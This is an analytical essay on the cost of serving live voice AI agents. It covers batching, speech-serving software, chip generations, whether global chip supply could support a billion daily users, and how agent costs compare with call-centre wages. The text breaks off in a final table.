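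At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 ms. Decode needs a full read for every output token, which comes to about 869 ms for the whole answer, whether the rack is serving one user or five hundred. Each user adds 0.5 ms for reading their own KV cache. The chips also need 1.5 ms of arithmetic per user, of which 1 ms is for prefill and 0.5 ms for decode. The rack can read and calculate at the same time, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two:

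time for the batch = the larger of (869 + 0.5B) ms and 1.5B ms

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch | Rack time per user | Speed for each user |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 874 ms | 87 ms | 1,144 tokens a second |
| 100 | 919 ms | 9.2 ms | 1,088 tokens a second |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1.5 ms | 766 tokens a second |
| 5,000 | 7,500 ms | 1.5 ms | 133 tokens a second |

Each added user lowers the cost per user until a batch reaches about 870 users, because more people share the 869 ms of reading. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and a bigger batch only slows replies for everyone. Serving 100 users at a time costs an operator about six times as much per user as serving 870, and serving ten costs nearly sixty times as much.

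The batch size at which batching stops saving money depends on the conversation. With 25,000 tokens of input, it is about 130 users, because the computation for each user grows so much that sharing each read of the model's weights from memory hardly matters. It can be higher in a live call, where most of the context is already cached and almost no prefill remains. By these formulas, larger batches would then keep saving money well past 870 users.

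Real racks also fall short of these figures. Sevilla estimates from 111 test runs on a closely related model that chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. Slower reading makes sharing more valuable, so the full saving would need more than 870 users. Speculative decoding lowers this number because it needs fewer full reads.

Large batches are fast enough for speech. An agent built on gpt-realtime-2.1 uses 20 tokens for each second that it talks, and even the 5,000-user batch in the table gives each user 133 tokens per second. Filling a large batch is harder. OpenAI can pool callers from thousands of companies, but its largest API customers can open only 500 sessions at once, and at any moment most callers aren't asking the backend for anything. A clinic chain that hosted its own trillion-parameter model for 100 callers would be near the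 expensive end of the table, so it would do better to buy tokens from a host that serves many customers.

Splitting the agent into a voice model and a backend also lowers the cost. The backend doesn't have to answer within a second, so it can run in large batches with text users. The voice model has to be quick, but it can be small. A model with nine billion parameters, like the one in Jarvis, takes up 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. A single H100 can read that from memory in about 1.4 ms, not much longer than the whole rack needs for the trillion-parameter model. A nearly empty batch then wastes time on one chip instead of 72.

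### What serving software has recovered

Kamahori and colleagues' VoxServe is the clearest example of software that raises output without slowing the reply. It serves text-to-speech models, in which a language model produces sound tokens and a codec turns each group of tokens into audio. In Qwen3-TTS, the main model they tested, each token covers 80 ms of speech and the codec handles ten tokens at a time.

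VoxServe takes advantage of the fixed pace at which listeners hear speech. The first piece of sound is urgent, but later pieces need only arrive before the earlier ones finish playing. In testing, an average request had about ten pieces, so roughly nine in ten could wait a little. VoxServe gives urgent pieces the whole chip for a few milliseconds. It saves up the others and processes them in batches on a small part of the chip, while the language model keeps running on the rest.

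On one H100, VoxServe handled 48 requests a second with at least 90% of replies starting within 200 ms and never stalling. The best competing system, SGLang-Omni, handled 32. Kamahori and colleagues started from a simple program in which the two parts took turns on the chip, then added improvements one at a time. The simple program handled 12 requests a second, so software alone quadrupled the chip's capacity at the same delay. Capacity also grew roughly in proportion to the number of chips, to 100 requests a second on two and 192 on four.

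Requiring consistent reply times can raise costs more than requiring fast ones. When Kamahori and colleagues required 99% of requests to meet the limit instead of 90%, VoxServe's capacity fell only from 48 to 44, but SGLang-Omni's fell from 32 to 12. Every few thousand requests, one of SGLang-Omni's processes stopped for more than half a second to clear unused data from memory, delaying every caller who arrived during the pause. Because of these pauses, an operator using SGLang-Omni would need almost three times as many chips to meet the limit for 99% of requests as for 90%.

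The average request produced 7.8 seconds of speech, so a single chip handling 48 requests a second can generate speech for about 370 voices at once. At the top H100 rent of $2.40 an hour, an hour of speech costs well under a cent. The cheapest text-to-speech service on LiveKit's list charges 54 cents for an hour of conversation. Commercial services may use larger models, and no operator keeps its chips fully used all day, but chip rent can't account for much of that price.

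Agents that also listen and reason serve far fewer people per chip:

| System | What the chips do | Chips | Users at once | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| VoxServe with Qwen3-TTS | Turn text into speech | One H100 | about 370 | within 200 ms for 90% |
| vLLM-Omni with Qwen3-Omni | Read text, answer in text and speech | Two H200s | 32 | 500 ms |
| vLLM-Omni with MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Run a full-duplex model on short English texts | One H200 | 8 | 1,533 ms |
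| AURA 2.0 | Watch video, hear questions, answer aloud | Two chips with about 140 GB of memory each | 16 | 601 ms |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because AURA 2.0's users had whole sessions open, including silences, while the users in the other rows were all waiting for or receiving an answer. Still, eight to sixteen users per chip is a reasonable figure for a complete agent today, though it depends heavily on the software. With 32 users, Qwen3-Omni took 1,065 ms to produce its first sound on the standard settings, and a newer version of the program that runs the model cut this to 500 ms.

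Such gains can come with errors. *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* describes a faster setup for MiniCPM-o 4.5 that served eight users with a delay of 658 ms instead of 1,533 ms and completed 2.6 times as many requests a second. But it didn't reliably stop talking and added unrelated speech to the end of 13% of its answers, so a clinic couldn't use it until someone fixed these problems.

MiniCPM-o's slow row also shows how a voice system reaches its capacity as it serves more users. The system took 0.18 seconds to produce a second of speech with one user and 0.9 seconds with eight, so a ninth or tenth user would probably have caused gaps in the sound.

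Full-duplex agents benefit less from VoxServe's approach. A turn-based agent can generate a long answer quickly, which frees the chip for other callers while the answer plays. A full-duplex model has to decide what to do next from what the caller is doing now, so it can't work far ahead. In vLLM-Omni's one test of a live full-duplex conversation, the model took slightly longer to produce its speech than the speech took to play, because the incoming sound set the pace. Operators can still batch many of these conversations together, but they have much less freedom over when to do the work.

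### Paying for spare capacity

Software can't remove the need to keep some capacity free, because queues grow sharply as a system fills up. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait is four times the average processing time when the server is busy 80% of the time, and nineteen times when it is busy 95% of the time. A company that answers phones can't accept the longer queue, so it has to leave more of its chips idle.

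VoxServe's output fell sharply when demand slightly exceeded its limit. It could handle 48 requests a second within the delay limit. When Kamahori and colleagues sent it 52, it kept postponing new requests to protect the ones that were already playing, and completed only 15 a second. With a different rule, which admits every new request at once, it still completed 48 a second at that load, although the speech started late. But under this safer rule, it could handle only 44 requests a second within the delay limit. An operator therefore has to give up some capacity to be safe, leave a margin below the limit, or send the excess elsewhere.

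Large operators need proportionally less spare capacity. Suppose that each agent in a turn-based service speaks 40% of the time, and that the operator accepts being short of capacity about 5% of the time. With ten calls, an average of four agents speak at once, but the operator needs capacity for six, which is 50% more than the average. With a thousand calls, the average is 400 and capacity for about 425 is enough, which is only 6% more. Like the batch-size calculation, this favours companies that can pool many callers.

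A silent agent costs less to run than it might seem. When AURA 2.0 decides to say nothing, which it does most of the time, it produces a single token and doesn't use its speech synthesiser. A silent session also takes up a little memory. In Sevilla's example, the rack has 13.4 terabytes, Kimi K2.6's parameters take half a terabyte, and an 8,000-token conversation takes about 280 megabytes. The remaining space would hold some 46,000 silent conversations, more than fifty times the 870 users beyond which larger batches stop saving money. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to explain OpenAI's standby charge, unless GPT-Live stores far more per conversation than Kimi K2.6 does. The charge more likely reflects reserved capacity or profit.

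The daily rise and fall in demand adds more to the cost, because an operator has to own or rent enough chips for the busiest hour. Suppose that a chip serves eight sessions at once, as in the test of AURA 2.0, and rents for $3 an hour. An hour of one session then costs 38 cents if the chip is always full. If the average load is 40% of the peak, it costs 94 cents, of which 56 cents pays for unused capacity.

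An operator with other work can use the chips that answer calls by day to summarise documents or generate training data at night, and a provider with customers in several time zones has flatter demand. But even a large provider can have trouble filling its quiet hours, as Anthropic's off-peak offer for Claude suggests. A start-up that only answers phones in one country and rents its chips by the year has to spread the whole cost over its daytime calls.

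### What newer chips change

Newer chips have made large models far cheaper to run. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and adds agents until the system misses a target for speed and delay. The company built the test around DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Nvidia reports that, at 30 tokens a second, its GB300 racks served 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt, against 1.4 and 2,600 for the older H200.

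Some of this gap comes from tuning. Nvidia submitted the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup and warns that the older chip may have more room to improve. The test also allows far more delay than a phone call would. 95% of requests must get their first token within ten seconds in the most relaxed category and within three seconds in the strictest.

The results also support the plateau in Sevilla's formulas. The news site Forkast reports that the GB300 served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second. That is about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt, almost exactly the same as at 30 tokens a second. Slowing each agent by a third let the rack serve more agents but didn't make tokens any cheaper. Batching seems to save as much as it can at these speeds, so a live agent that talks at 20 tokens a second doesn't have to give up any savings.

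New chips help less where operators serve few users at a time. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested chips for SemiAnalysis on recorded coding sessions. Nvidia's B300 gave 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. But on DeepSeek V4 Pro with few simultaneous users, the old H200 was competitive per dollar with the newer B200. It fell behind as the load grew because it lacked enough memory for many users' caches. They also found that some systems reached very high output only by making users wait much longer for the first token, which isn't an option for a live agent.

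Small speech models gain the least from faster chips. When Kamahori and colleagues moved VoxServe from an H100 to a B200, whose memory is 2.4 times as fast, capacity rose from 48 requests a second to 52, or from 44 to 52 under the stricter 99% requirement. The model, Qwen3-TTS, has only 1.7 billion parameters and didn't fully use even the H100, since its language model kept at least 93% of its speed on about four-fifths of that chip's processing units. Moving it to a B200 would make speech more expensive if the B200 costs over about a fifth more to rent.

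Hardware progress will therefore probably cut the cost of the backend faster than the cost of the voice. Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its next rack, Vera Rubin, as from the GB300, with DeepSeek V4 Pro running at 160 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a cost per token up to 35 times lower. Both figures are maximums, so typical gains will be smaller. But if customers got the full 35-fold saving, an hour of GPT-6.2 Astra as a backend would fall from about $1.85 to about five cents. A clinic could then give every caller a strong model, but the voice would still cost about $3 an hour unless OpenAI also found a way to serve more callers on each chip.

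### Faster memory

Some chips, such as Groq's, avoid the cost of small batches by keeping the parameters in fast memory on the chip. Reading the parameters then takes almost no time, so the 869 ms in Sevilla's formula nearly vanishes, and serving a user in a small batch costs little more than serving one in a large batch. Artificial Analysis bases its categories on services customers can already buy, and the fastest category it plans for GPT OSS 120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, requires 2,000 tokens a second and a first token within one second.

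The drawback of on-chip memory is its small size. Groq's first chip holds about 230 megabytes, so the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 would need more than two thousand chips. A nine-billion-parameter voice model would need about twenty. An operator has to buy or rent the whole set before serving the first caller, and can recover that cost only if enough people share the chips. This could still make sense for a large provider, which would get both quick replies and a high load. A small company would again face a large fixed cost, this time for chips instead of reading time.

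### Running the agent on a phone or home computer

If the model runs on the user's own device, the operator doesn't pay for any chips, so silence and the daily peak in demand don't add to its costs. The sound also doesn't have to travel to a data centre and back.

The device has to read the whole model from memory for every token, though, with no other users to share each read. A recent high-end phone can read roughly 80 gigabytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, a nine-billion-parameter model would produce at most about 18 tokens a second. Qwen3-TTS needs 12.5 steps for each second of speech, so a model of that size could barely generate speech fast enough and would have almost no capacity left for listening or working out an answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters could produce more than 90 tokens a second, but small models know much less, as the gap between the two versions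 of VocalNet2 showed.

Laptops and home computers have faster memory than phones and can run larger models. Kyutai's 2024 full-duplex model, Moshi, runs on a MacBook. Artificial Analysis now benchmarks phones that run small open models and plans to add laptops and workstations in late 2026.

A small model on a phone could listen, handle pauses and say "mhmm", and pass difficult requests to a large model in a data centre, much as GPT-Live passes them to its backend. The operator would then pay only for the requests that need a strong model, and those can run in large batches because they can wait a second or two. This arrangement suits a language tutor or a companion app, which can run on the user's own phone. A clinic can't run its agent on the phones of patients who call, so it would have to run the listening model on a computer in its own office or keep paying a provider for it.

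## Whether there are enough chips for mass use

In the measurements above, one chip can serve from eight to several hundred live conversations, depending on the system. A single clinic can rent enough chips at either end of that range. But if a billion people talked to agents every day, there might not be enough chips in the world to serve them, however much they were willing to pay.

### What the existing chips could produce

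In May 2026 Sevilla estimated how much text Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they did nothing else. The estimate covers all 3.4 million Blackwell chips (GB200s and GB300s) that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Sevilla assumed that every chip runs a model like Kimi K2.6 and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

Sevilla corrected the formulas for a single rack to match the 111 test runs. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack on short requests from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The totals below are the corrected output per rack multiplied by the 48,000 racks in existence, with the faster GB300s counted separately.

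| Input tokens per 1,000 tokens of output | Typical use | Output of all the Blackwell chips |
|---:|---|---:|
| 8,000 | Ordinary chat | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 | Coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long coding session | 500 million |

Output falls fortyfold between the top and bottom rows because longer input means more prefill and a larger KV cache. The top row also relies on extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The uncorrected formulas overestimated output fivefold on average, though by less on the busiest systems.

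Even so, total capacity looks large compared with current use. Sevilla cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Most of these are input tokens. If eight in nine are, the world's output is about 560 million tokens a second, under 3% of what the Blackwell chips could produce on short requests. If all the traffic came from very long sessions, it would use about 8% of capacity.

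Providers ran short anyway, for reasons this calculation leaves out. Patel estimates that the leading labs use only about 40% of their computing to serve customers. Sevilla guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6, so each GPT-5.5 token would take more computing.

### Supply and demand

Sevilla expects the capacity to run a fixed-size model to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Token traffic has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. At those rates, the share of capacity in use roughly triples each year, so a 3% share would reach 100% in a little over three years and an 8% share in under two and a half.

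Sevilla thinks the crunch will come sooner and may have already started, because software engineers could use far more AI than they do. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as people at those companies, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips can't produce 4 billion a second in long coding sessions.

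The tenfold growth is the weakest number here, as Sevilla admits. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the traffic are, and a token from a small model needs much less computing than one from Kimi K2.6. Falling prices also encouraged some of the growth. If the computing needed per token fell threefold a year, demand for chips would grow no faster than supply. Gundlach and colleagues found that better models and software save about that much at constant quality. But many users run a better model instead of keeping the saving, and then demand outgrows supply.

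Chip capacity for agents has also grown faster than Sevilla projected. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that companies' purchased chips grew 4.6-fold over the year in their capacity to run AI agents, but only 2.6-fold in raw arithmetic speed, counted in 8-bit operations.

The two measures differ because chips also have to read from memory and, when a large model is split across many chips, exchange results for every token. Li's index (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026) therefore includes memory and the connections between chips. Newer systems have improved a great deal on both. An H200 server closely links eight chips, and a GB300 rack links 72. NVIDIA reports that the rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 server with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3, which has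 2.8 trillion parameters. These are the seller's best cases, but larger models should gain more because they have to be split across more chips.

Live agents get only part of this benefit. The backend is a large text model, so its capacity may well be growing as fast as Li's index. A small voice model fits on one chip, so it makes little use of the connections between chips, and VoxServe gained little from faster memory. The 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic is a better guide to the growth in the voice model's capacity, though it may be too high.

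Raw computing power may also grow more slowly than Sevilla assumed. The computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months, about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that continues, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate.

### A billion people for half an hour a day

If one billion people each talked to an agent for 30 minutes a day, they would use 500 million session-hours a day, or an average of about 21 million simultaneous sessions. Use would vary over the day. If the peak were 2.5 times the average, it would reach about 52 million simultaneous sessions.

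This is far more than people use today. If the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week did so for ten minutes a week, OpenAI would have about 370,000 simultaneous sessions at the same kind of peak. The mass-use case is 140 times larger.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were installed and running. If sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be around 50 million at the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million running. The last column of the table uses the 40 million figure, which is a rough extrapolation.

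| What the chips do | Sessions per chip | Chips needed at the peak | Share of chips running |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turn text into speech only (VoxServe) | 370 | 0.14 million | 0.4% |
| Run a voice agent, assumed figure | 100 | 0.52 million | 1% |
| Answer in text and speech (Qwen3-Omni) | 16 | 3.3 million | 8% |
| Run a full-duplex model (MiniCPM-o 4.5), or watch video and talk (AURA 2.0) | 8 | 6.5 million | 16% |
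| Generate live video, four viewers per chip | 4 | 13 million | 33% |
| Generate live video, one viewer per chip | 1 | 52 million | 130% |
| Generate live video, four chips per viewer | 0.25 | 208 million | 520% |

At 100 voice sessions per chip, a billion people would need about half a million chips, which the world could easily spare. Based on measurements of complete agents, they would need 3 to 6.5 million. Nobody could set aside that many quickly, but even 6.5 million is less than a fifth of the chips now running. If the number of running chips grows 2.5-fold in 2027, the higher estimate will be about 6% of them, even if the software doesn't improve.

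The measured figures probably overstate how many chips a large operator would need, because the Qwen3-Omni test left out silences. In a real conversation the agent might be answering 40% of the time, so the same two chips could serve about 80 sessions, lowering the total from 3.3 million chips to 1.3 million.

A second check uses Sevilla's estimate that the Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second on short requests. If an agent speaks half the time at 20 tokens a second, 52 million sessions produce about 520 million tokens a second, or 2.6% of that total. About 90,000 chips would therefore be enough, each serving nearly 600 sessions. One Blackwell chip counts as about 2.4 H100s, so this is roughly 240 sessions per H100-equivalent, thirty times the figure measured for AURA 2.0. And Sevilla's estimate is for a trillion-parameter model, about a hundred times the size of the voice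 model in Jarvis.

Some of that thirtyfold gap exists because AURA 2.0 also has to process sound and video. But the tests ran new software on one or two chips with a handful of users, while Sevilla's figures describe well-tuned racks serving hundreds of users at a time. For voice, 100 sessions per chip looks like a reasonable target for a large company but an optimistic one for a small company.

The backend needs chips too. If each session sent it one request a minute, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it would have to generate about 870 million tokens a second at the peak. That would take about 150,000 Blackwell chips, or 4% of those sold by the end of 2025. With 25,000 tokens of input per request the share would be 14%, and with 128,000 the backend would need 1.7 times as many Blackwell chips as existed.

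Looking up a free appointment is at the short end of that range. A support agent that searches long manuals while the customer waits could be well towards the long end, and the search might use more computing than the voice does. Caching would considerably reduce the computing needed, since Sevilla treats each request as new.

For scale, Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion text agents could run at once, assuming they all use cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). The 52 million live sessions would be under 3% of that. Voice alone doesn't need enough chips to cause a shortage, so a shortage of chips for voice would have to come from competition with other work, mainly coding.

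Generating live video for the billion users would take more than all the chips now running at one chip per viewer, and still a third of them at four viewers per chip. There is no public measurement of how many viewers of a commercial avatar can share a chip, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate much narrower than 13 million to 208 million chips. Anywhere in that range, live video for a billion people isn't possible soon unless the models need much less computing power. A few million customer service calls with an avatar are well within reach, since a million simultaneous viewers would need only a million chips even at one chip each.

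### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of all the AI computing capacity in operation. OpenAI used them for research and training as well as for serving about a billion users. Anthropic probably had a little over one million and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000.

A voice service for a billion people would have needed nearly four times OpenAI's entire fleet at eight sessions per chip, but less than a third of it at 100 per chip. The choice of software therefore determines whether OpenAI could run such a service. OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its computing power each year. If it does so again in 2026, it will have almost 7 million H100-equivalents, just enough to run the service at eight sessions per chip, with no capacity left for anything else.

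Google is in a better position. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, some 5 million H100-equivalents. About half of that capacity goes to its cloud business, and Google uses some of the rest to recommend videos and ads. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Google could cover the pessimistic voice case with less than a year of deliveries at that rate. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and also uses some of them to recommend posts and ads.

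Most of the world's AI computing was outside the five best-equipped labs at the end of 2025, so a start-up could still rent some. Renting may become harder if OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, because their share would double in about two and a half years. A company selling voice agents would then depend more on buying tokens from its largest competitors.

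Location also matters more for live agents than for other AI, such as agents that write reports, whose users don't need an instant reply. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most of the billion users would live elsewhere. A signal takes roughly a fifth of a second to travel from India to the American east coast and back, which is as much time as Kamahori and colleagues allow for the first sound to appear. An operator can accept the extra delay or compete for the much smaller number of chips near its users.

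China has plenty of computing capacity for voice agents but little compared with the United States. The AI data centre that Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Horinger's capacity equals about 105,000 H100 chips, which could serve about 16 million people for half an hour a day at eight voice sessions per chip.

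### Power, memory and building sites

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the voice service would need 0.6 gigawatts at 100 sessions per chip and about 7 gigawatts at eight. Generated video at one chip per viewer would need about 58 gigawatts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that all AI worldwide would use about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Newer chips do more work per watt, so these power needs should fall, but by less for small voice models than for the large models in Nvidia's comparisons.

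Memory looks sufficient for ordinary calls. At Sevilla's 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, all 52 million conversations would need about 15 million gigabytes, under 2% of the roughly 800 million in the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025. If each session ran to 128,000 tokens, as one with a camera can do in well under an hour, they would need nearly 30%. Memory speed is a more common problem than memory size. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the memory system one of the hardest parts of AI infrastructure (Read, 2026, *Why Is AI Inference Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?*). Still, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown about 4.1-fold a year, faster than their total computing power.

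Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the clinic's booking software and pass data to and from the AI chips. Chatbots used one CPU for every four or eight AI chips, but Quartz (2026) reports that AMD, which makes both, sees agents moving towards one for one. In OpenAI's test before the GPT-Live launch, a supporting component reached capacity before the graphics chips did, which suggests that live agents have similar needs. An operator could therefore have enough AI chips for a service but too few supporting components to run it.

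The chips also need data centers. Colossus 2 holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion site should hold 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. The pessimistic voice case would fill more than four sites the size of Colossus 2, and video at one chip per viewer would fill about 35.

Local opposition could delay such sites. Linford (2026) reports in *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI* that in November Belgium halted Google's nearly finished data centre at Farciennes after its permit was revoked. SemiAnalysis found that 13 states have 70% of the data-centre capacity that American companies plan to add in 2028. Nine candidates for governor in the November elections wanted to pause new construction, according to Linford's *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*. A pause would have little effect on voice agents, which could run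 on a modest share of the chips already installed, but a much larger effect on live video, which needs several more years of construction before it could reach a billion people.

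## Which uses can pay for themselves

OpenAI charges $3 for an hour of live voice, and a phone line and backend bring the total to between $5 and $7. Whether that is cheap depends on what the hour replaces or earns. An American call centre pays several times as much for an hour of a person's conversation, while an app funded by advertising may earn a few cents from the same hour.

### Replacing paid work

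The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of customer service representatives at $20.59 an hour in May 2024. Benefits make up about 30% of what private American employers spend on staff, so the full cost is around $29 an hour. Staff also spend part of each shift waiting for calls, taking breaks and typing up notes. If they talk to callers for two-thirds of their paid time, an hour of conversation costs the employer about $43.50. GPT-Live on a phone line, with GPT-6.2 Astra as its backend, costs about $6.65 an hour, and the employer pays for it only during calls.

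Labour costs far less in the Philippines and India. The legal minimum wage in Metro Manila was 695 pesos a day from July 2025, or about $1.50 an hour. Call centres there pay more, very roughly 30,000 pesos a month, or about $3 an hour. Indian call centres pay perhaps $1 to $1.50 an hour. A foreign company pays an outsourcing firm more like $10 an hour for a Filipino agent, because the fee also covers managers, offices and the firm's profit. All these figures except the minimum wage are rough and vary a good deal by city and employer.

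An American airline therefore compares the AI's price with $10 an hour and a clinic in Manila compares it with $3, though OpenAI charges both the same. Even the cheap cascade on LiveKit's price list costs $2.87 an hour, including $1.80 for the phone line, hosting and monitoring. That $1.80 is more than an hour's pay at Manila's minimum wage, so even with free models, the AI would undercut the lowest-paid staff only if local phone and hosting services were cheaper than LiveKit's.

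When nobody would otherwise have answered a call, the agent's cost should be compared with the cost of missing the call rather than with wages. If a patient phones a closed clinic at nine in the evening, a five-minute conversation with the agent costs about 55 cents. Without the agent, the clinic loses the booking or someone has to return a message in the morning. This use probably pays for itself in Manila as well as in Ohio.

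### When the agent fails

Comparing hourly costs makes a bad agent look cheaper than it is, because a person has to deal with the calls it gets wrong. OpenAI advises developers to compare the cost per successful task, including failures and retries. The Next Web's formula also includes human handling, testing and operations, and divides the total by the number of successful outcomes.

Take a five-minute call, and suppose that every failed call goes to a person who starts again from the beginning:

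cost per completed call = cost of the agent's call + (share of calls that fail × cost of a person's call)

The table compares two agents. The cheap one, the $2.87 cascade, completes half its calls. The strong one, GPT-Live with Astra at $6.65 an hour, completes four in five. These success rates are illustrative, but they are close to the best results on the harder and easier benchmarks of phone agents, respectively. As before, staff talk for two-thirds of their paid time.

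| Who takes the failed calls | Person only | Cheap agent, then a person | Strong agent, then a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American staff, $29 an hour | $3.63 | $2.05 | $1.28 |
| Offshore contractor, $10 an hour | $1.25 | $0.86 | $0.80 |
| A Filipino company's own staff, $3 an hour | $0.38 | $0.43 | $0.63 |

In the United States the strong agent has by far the lowest total cost, although it costs more than twice as much to run as the cheap agent. The cheap agent would cost more overall even if it were free to run, because the people who fix its mistakes would still cost $1.81 a call. In Manila the cheap agent costs less overall than the strong one, and using no agent costs the least.

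For the American company, halving the price of the strong agent saves 28 cents a call, and halving its failures saves 36 cents. Both are small next to the $2.35 the company saves by using the agent at all. For the Filipino company, halving the failures still leaves the agent more expensive than a person, while halving the price brings it down to 35 cents, just below the cost of staff. So serving cost can determine whether a low-wage employer uses an agent at all, but in a high-wage country it mostly affects how much the employer saves.

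This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the agent fails within the usual five minutes. If the agent books the wrong patient in one call out of fifty without anyone noticing, and each mistake costs $50 to fix, these mistakes add an average of $1 per call, which is more than the whole AI bill. In a long interview, as The Next Web points out, a call that fails in minute 34 wastes far more than one that fails in minute 1.

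It also treats every minute of staff time saved as money saved. For *Working with AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic carried out 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, and heard about few layoffs but less hiring. A call centre with high turnover can turn saved minutes into lower pay costs within months by not replacing people who leave. A clinic with one receptionist can't cut part of her job, so it gains only if she has other useful work to do. The interviewees also said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around the AI, which takes management time that a price per minute doesn't include.

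### Gartner's $3 forecast

These costs can be used to test Gartner's forecast that by 2030 an AI-resolved case will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore agents cost. Gartner analyst Patrick Quinlan said that full automation "will be prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

Short calls now cost well below $3. A five-minute call with the strong agent costs 55 cents, or 69 cents for each call it completes, so the price would have to rise more than fourfold to reach $3. For twelve-minute calls, the cost per completed call is already $1.66 and would have to rise only 1.8-fold. At $10 an hour, an offshore contractor would charge $3 for the same twelve minutes of conversation, so Gartner's comparison with people abroad is about right for calls of that length.

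Whether the price rises that much depends mainly on the backend. If the Astra backend became five times as expensive, in line with Gartner's forecast for multi-step jobs, while voice and phone charges stayed the same, the twelve-minute call would cost about $3.50 per resolution and the five-minute call still under $1.50. But people would also take longer on harder cases.

Two of Gartner's other reasons are weaker. It expects AI companies to stop subsidising their customers, but OpenAI's voice prices already look well above its costs. It also cites more expensive data centres, though prices for small models have recently fallen. The software developer Simon Willison lists Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. In late July OpenAI had cut the price of Luna's predecessor to 20 cents and $1.20.

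Gartner's best reason is the cost of skilled people. Clark stresses in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that companies must also pay for the software that coordinates the model and the controls that govern it. Suppose a company spends $600,000 a year on the team that runs its agent. That is 12 cents per case if the agent resolves five million cases a year, but $6 per case if it resolves 100,000. A small company that builds its own agent could therefore spend more than $3 per case even if the price of computing stayed the same. It would do better to buy the agent from a supplier that shares one team among many customers.

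Gartner also predicts that rules guaranteeing access to a human will raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. If three in ten callers asked for a person straight away, the American company's average cost with the strong agent would rise from $1.28 to $1.98 a call. Cheaper chips would do little to reduce that increase, because it comes from wages.

### Subscriptions and advertising

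Consumer products have more trouble covering their costs, because each user pays a fixed fee or nothing. Someone who talks to GPT-Live for an hour a day uses about $90 of it a month at the developer price. A $20 monthly subscription covers 13 minutes a day, or 37 minutes with a cheaper speech model such as Gemini 3.8 Live, at about $1.09 an hour.

OpenAI pays its own serving cost rather than the developer price. If that cost is around 90 cents an hour, a rough estimate from its likely margin, a subscriber who talks for an hour a day costs it $27 a month, which is still more than the subscription price. Most subscribers talk much less than that, which helps a general plan more than it helps a companion app.

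Advertising brings in much less. Meta, which sells advertising about as well as any company, took in about $164 billion in 2024 from some 3.3 billion daily users, or roughly $4 a month each. If each user spent an hour a day in its apps, that would be about 13 cents an hour. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada but only about $5.50 per user in Asia and the Pacific. A free, ad-funded voice companion could therefore become viable in America years before it does in India, even though a chip costs about the same in both.

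| Use | What an hour of talk saves or earns | Price of the hour now | Fall in price needed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| American call centre | $43.50 | $6.65 | None |
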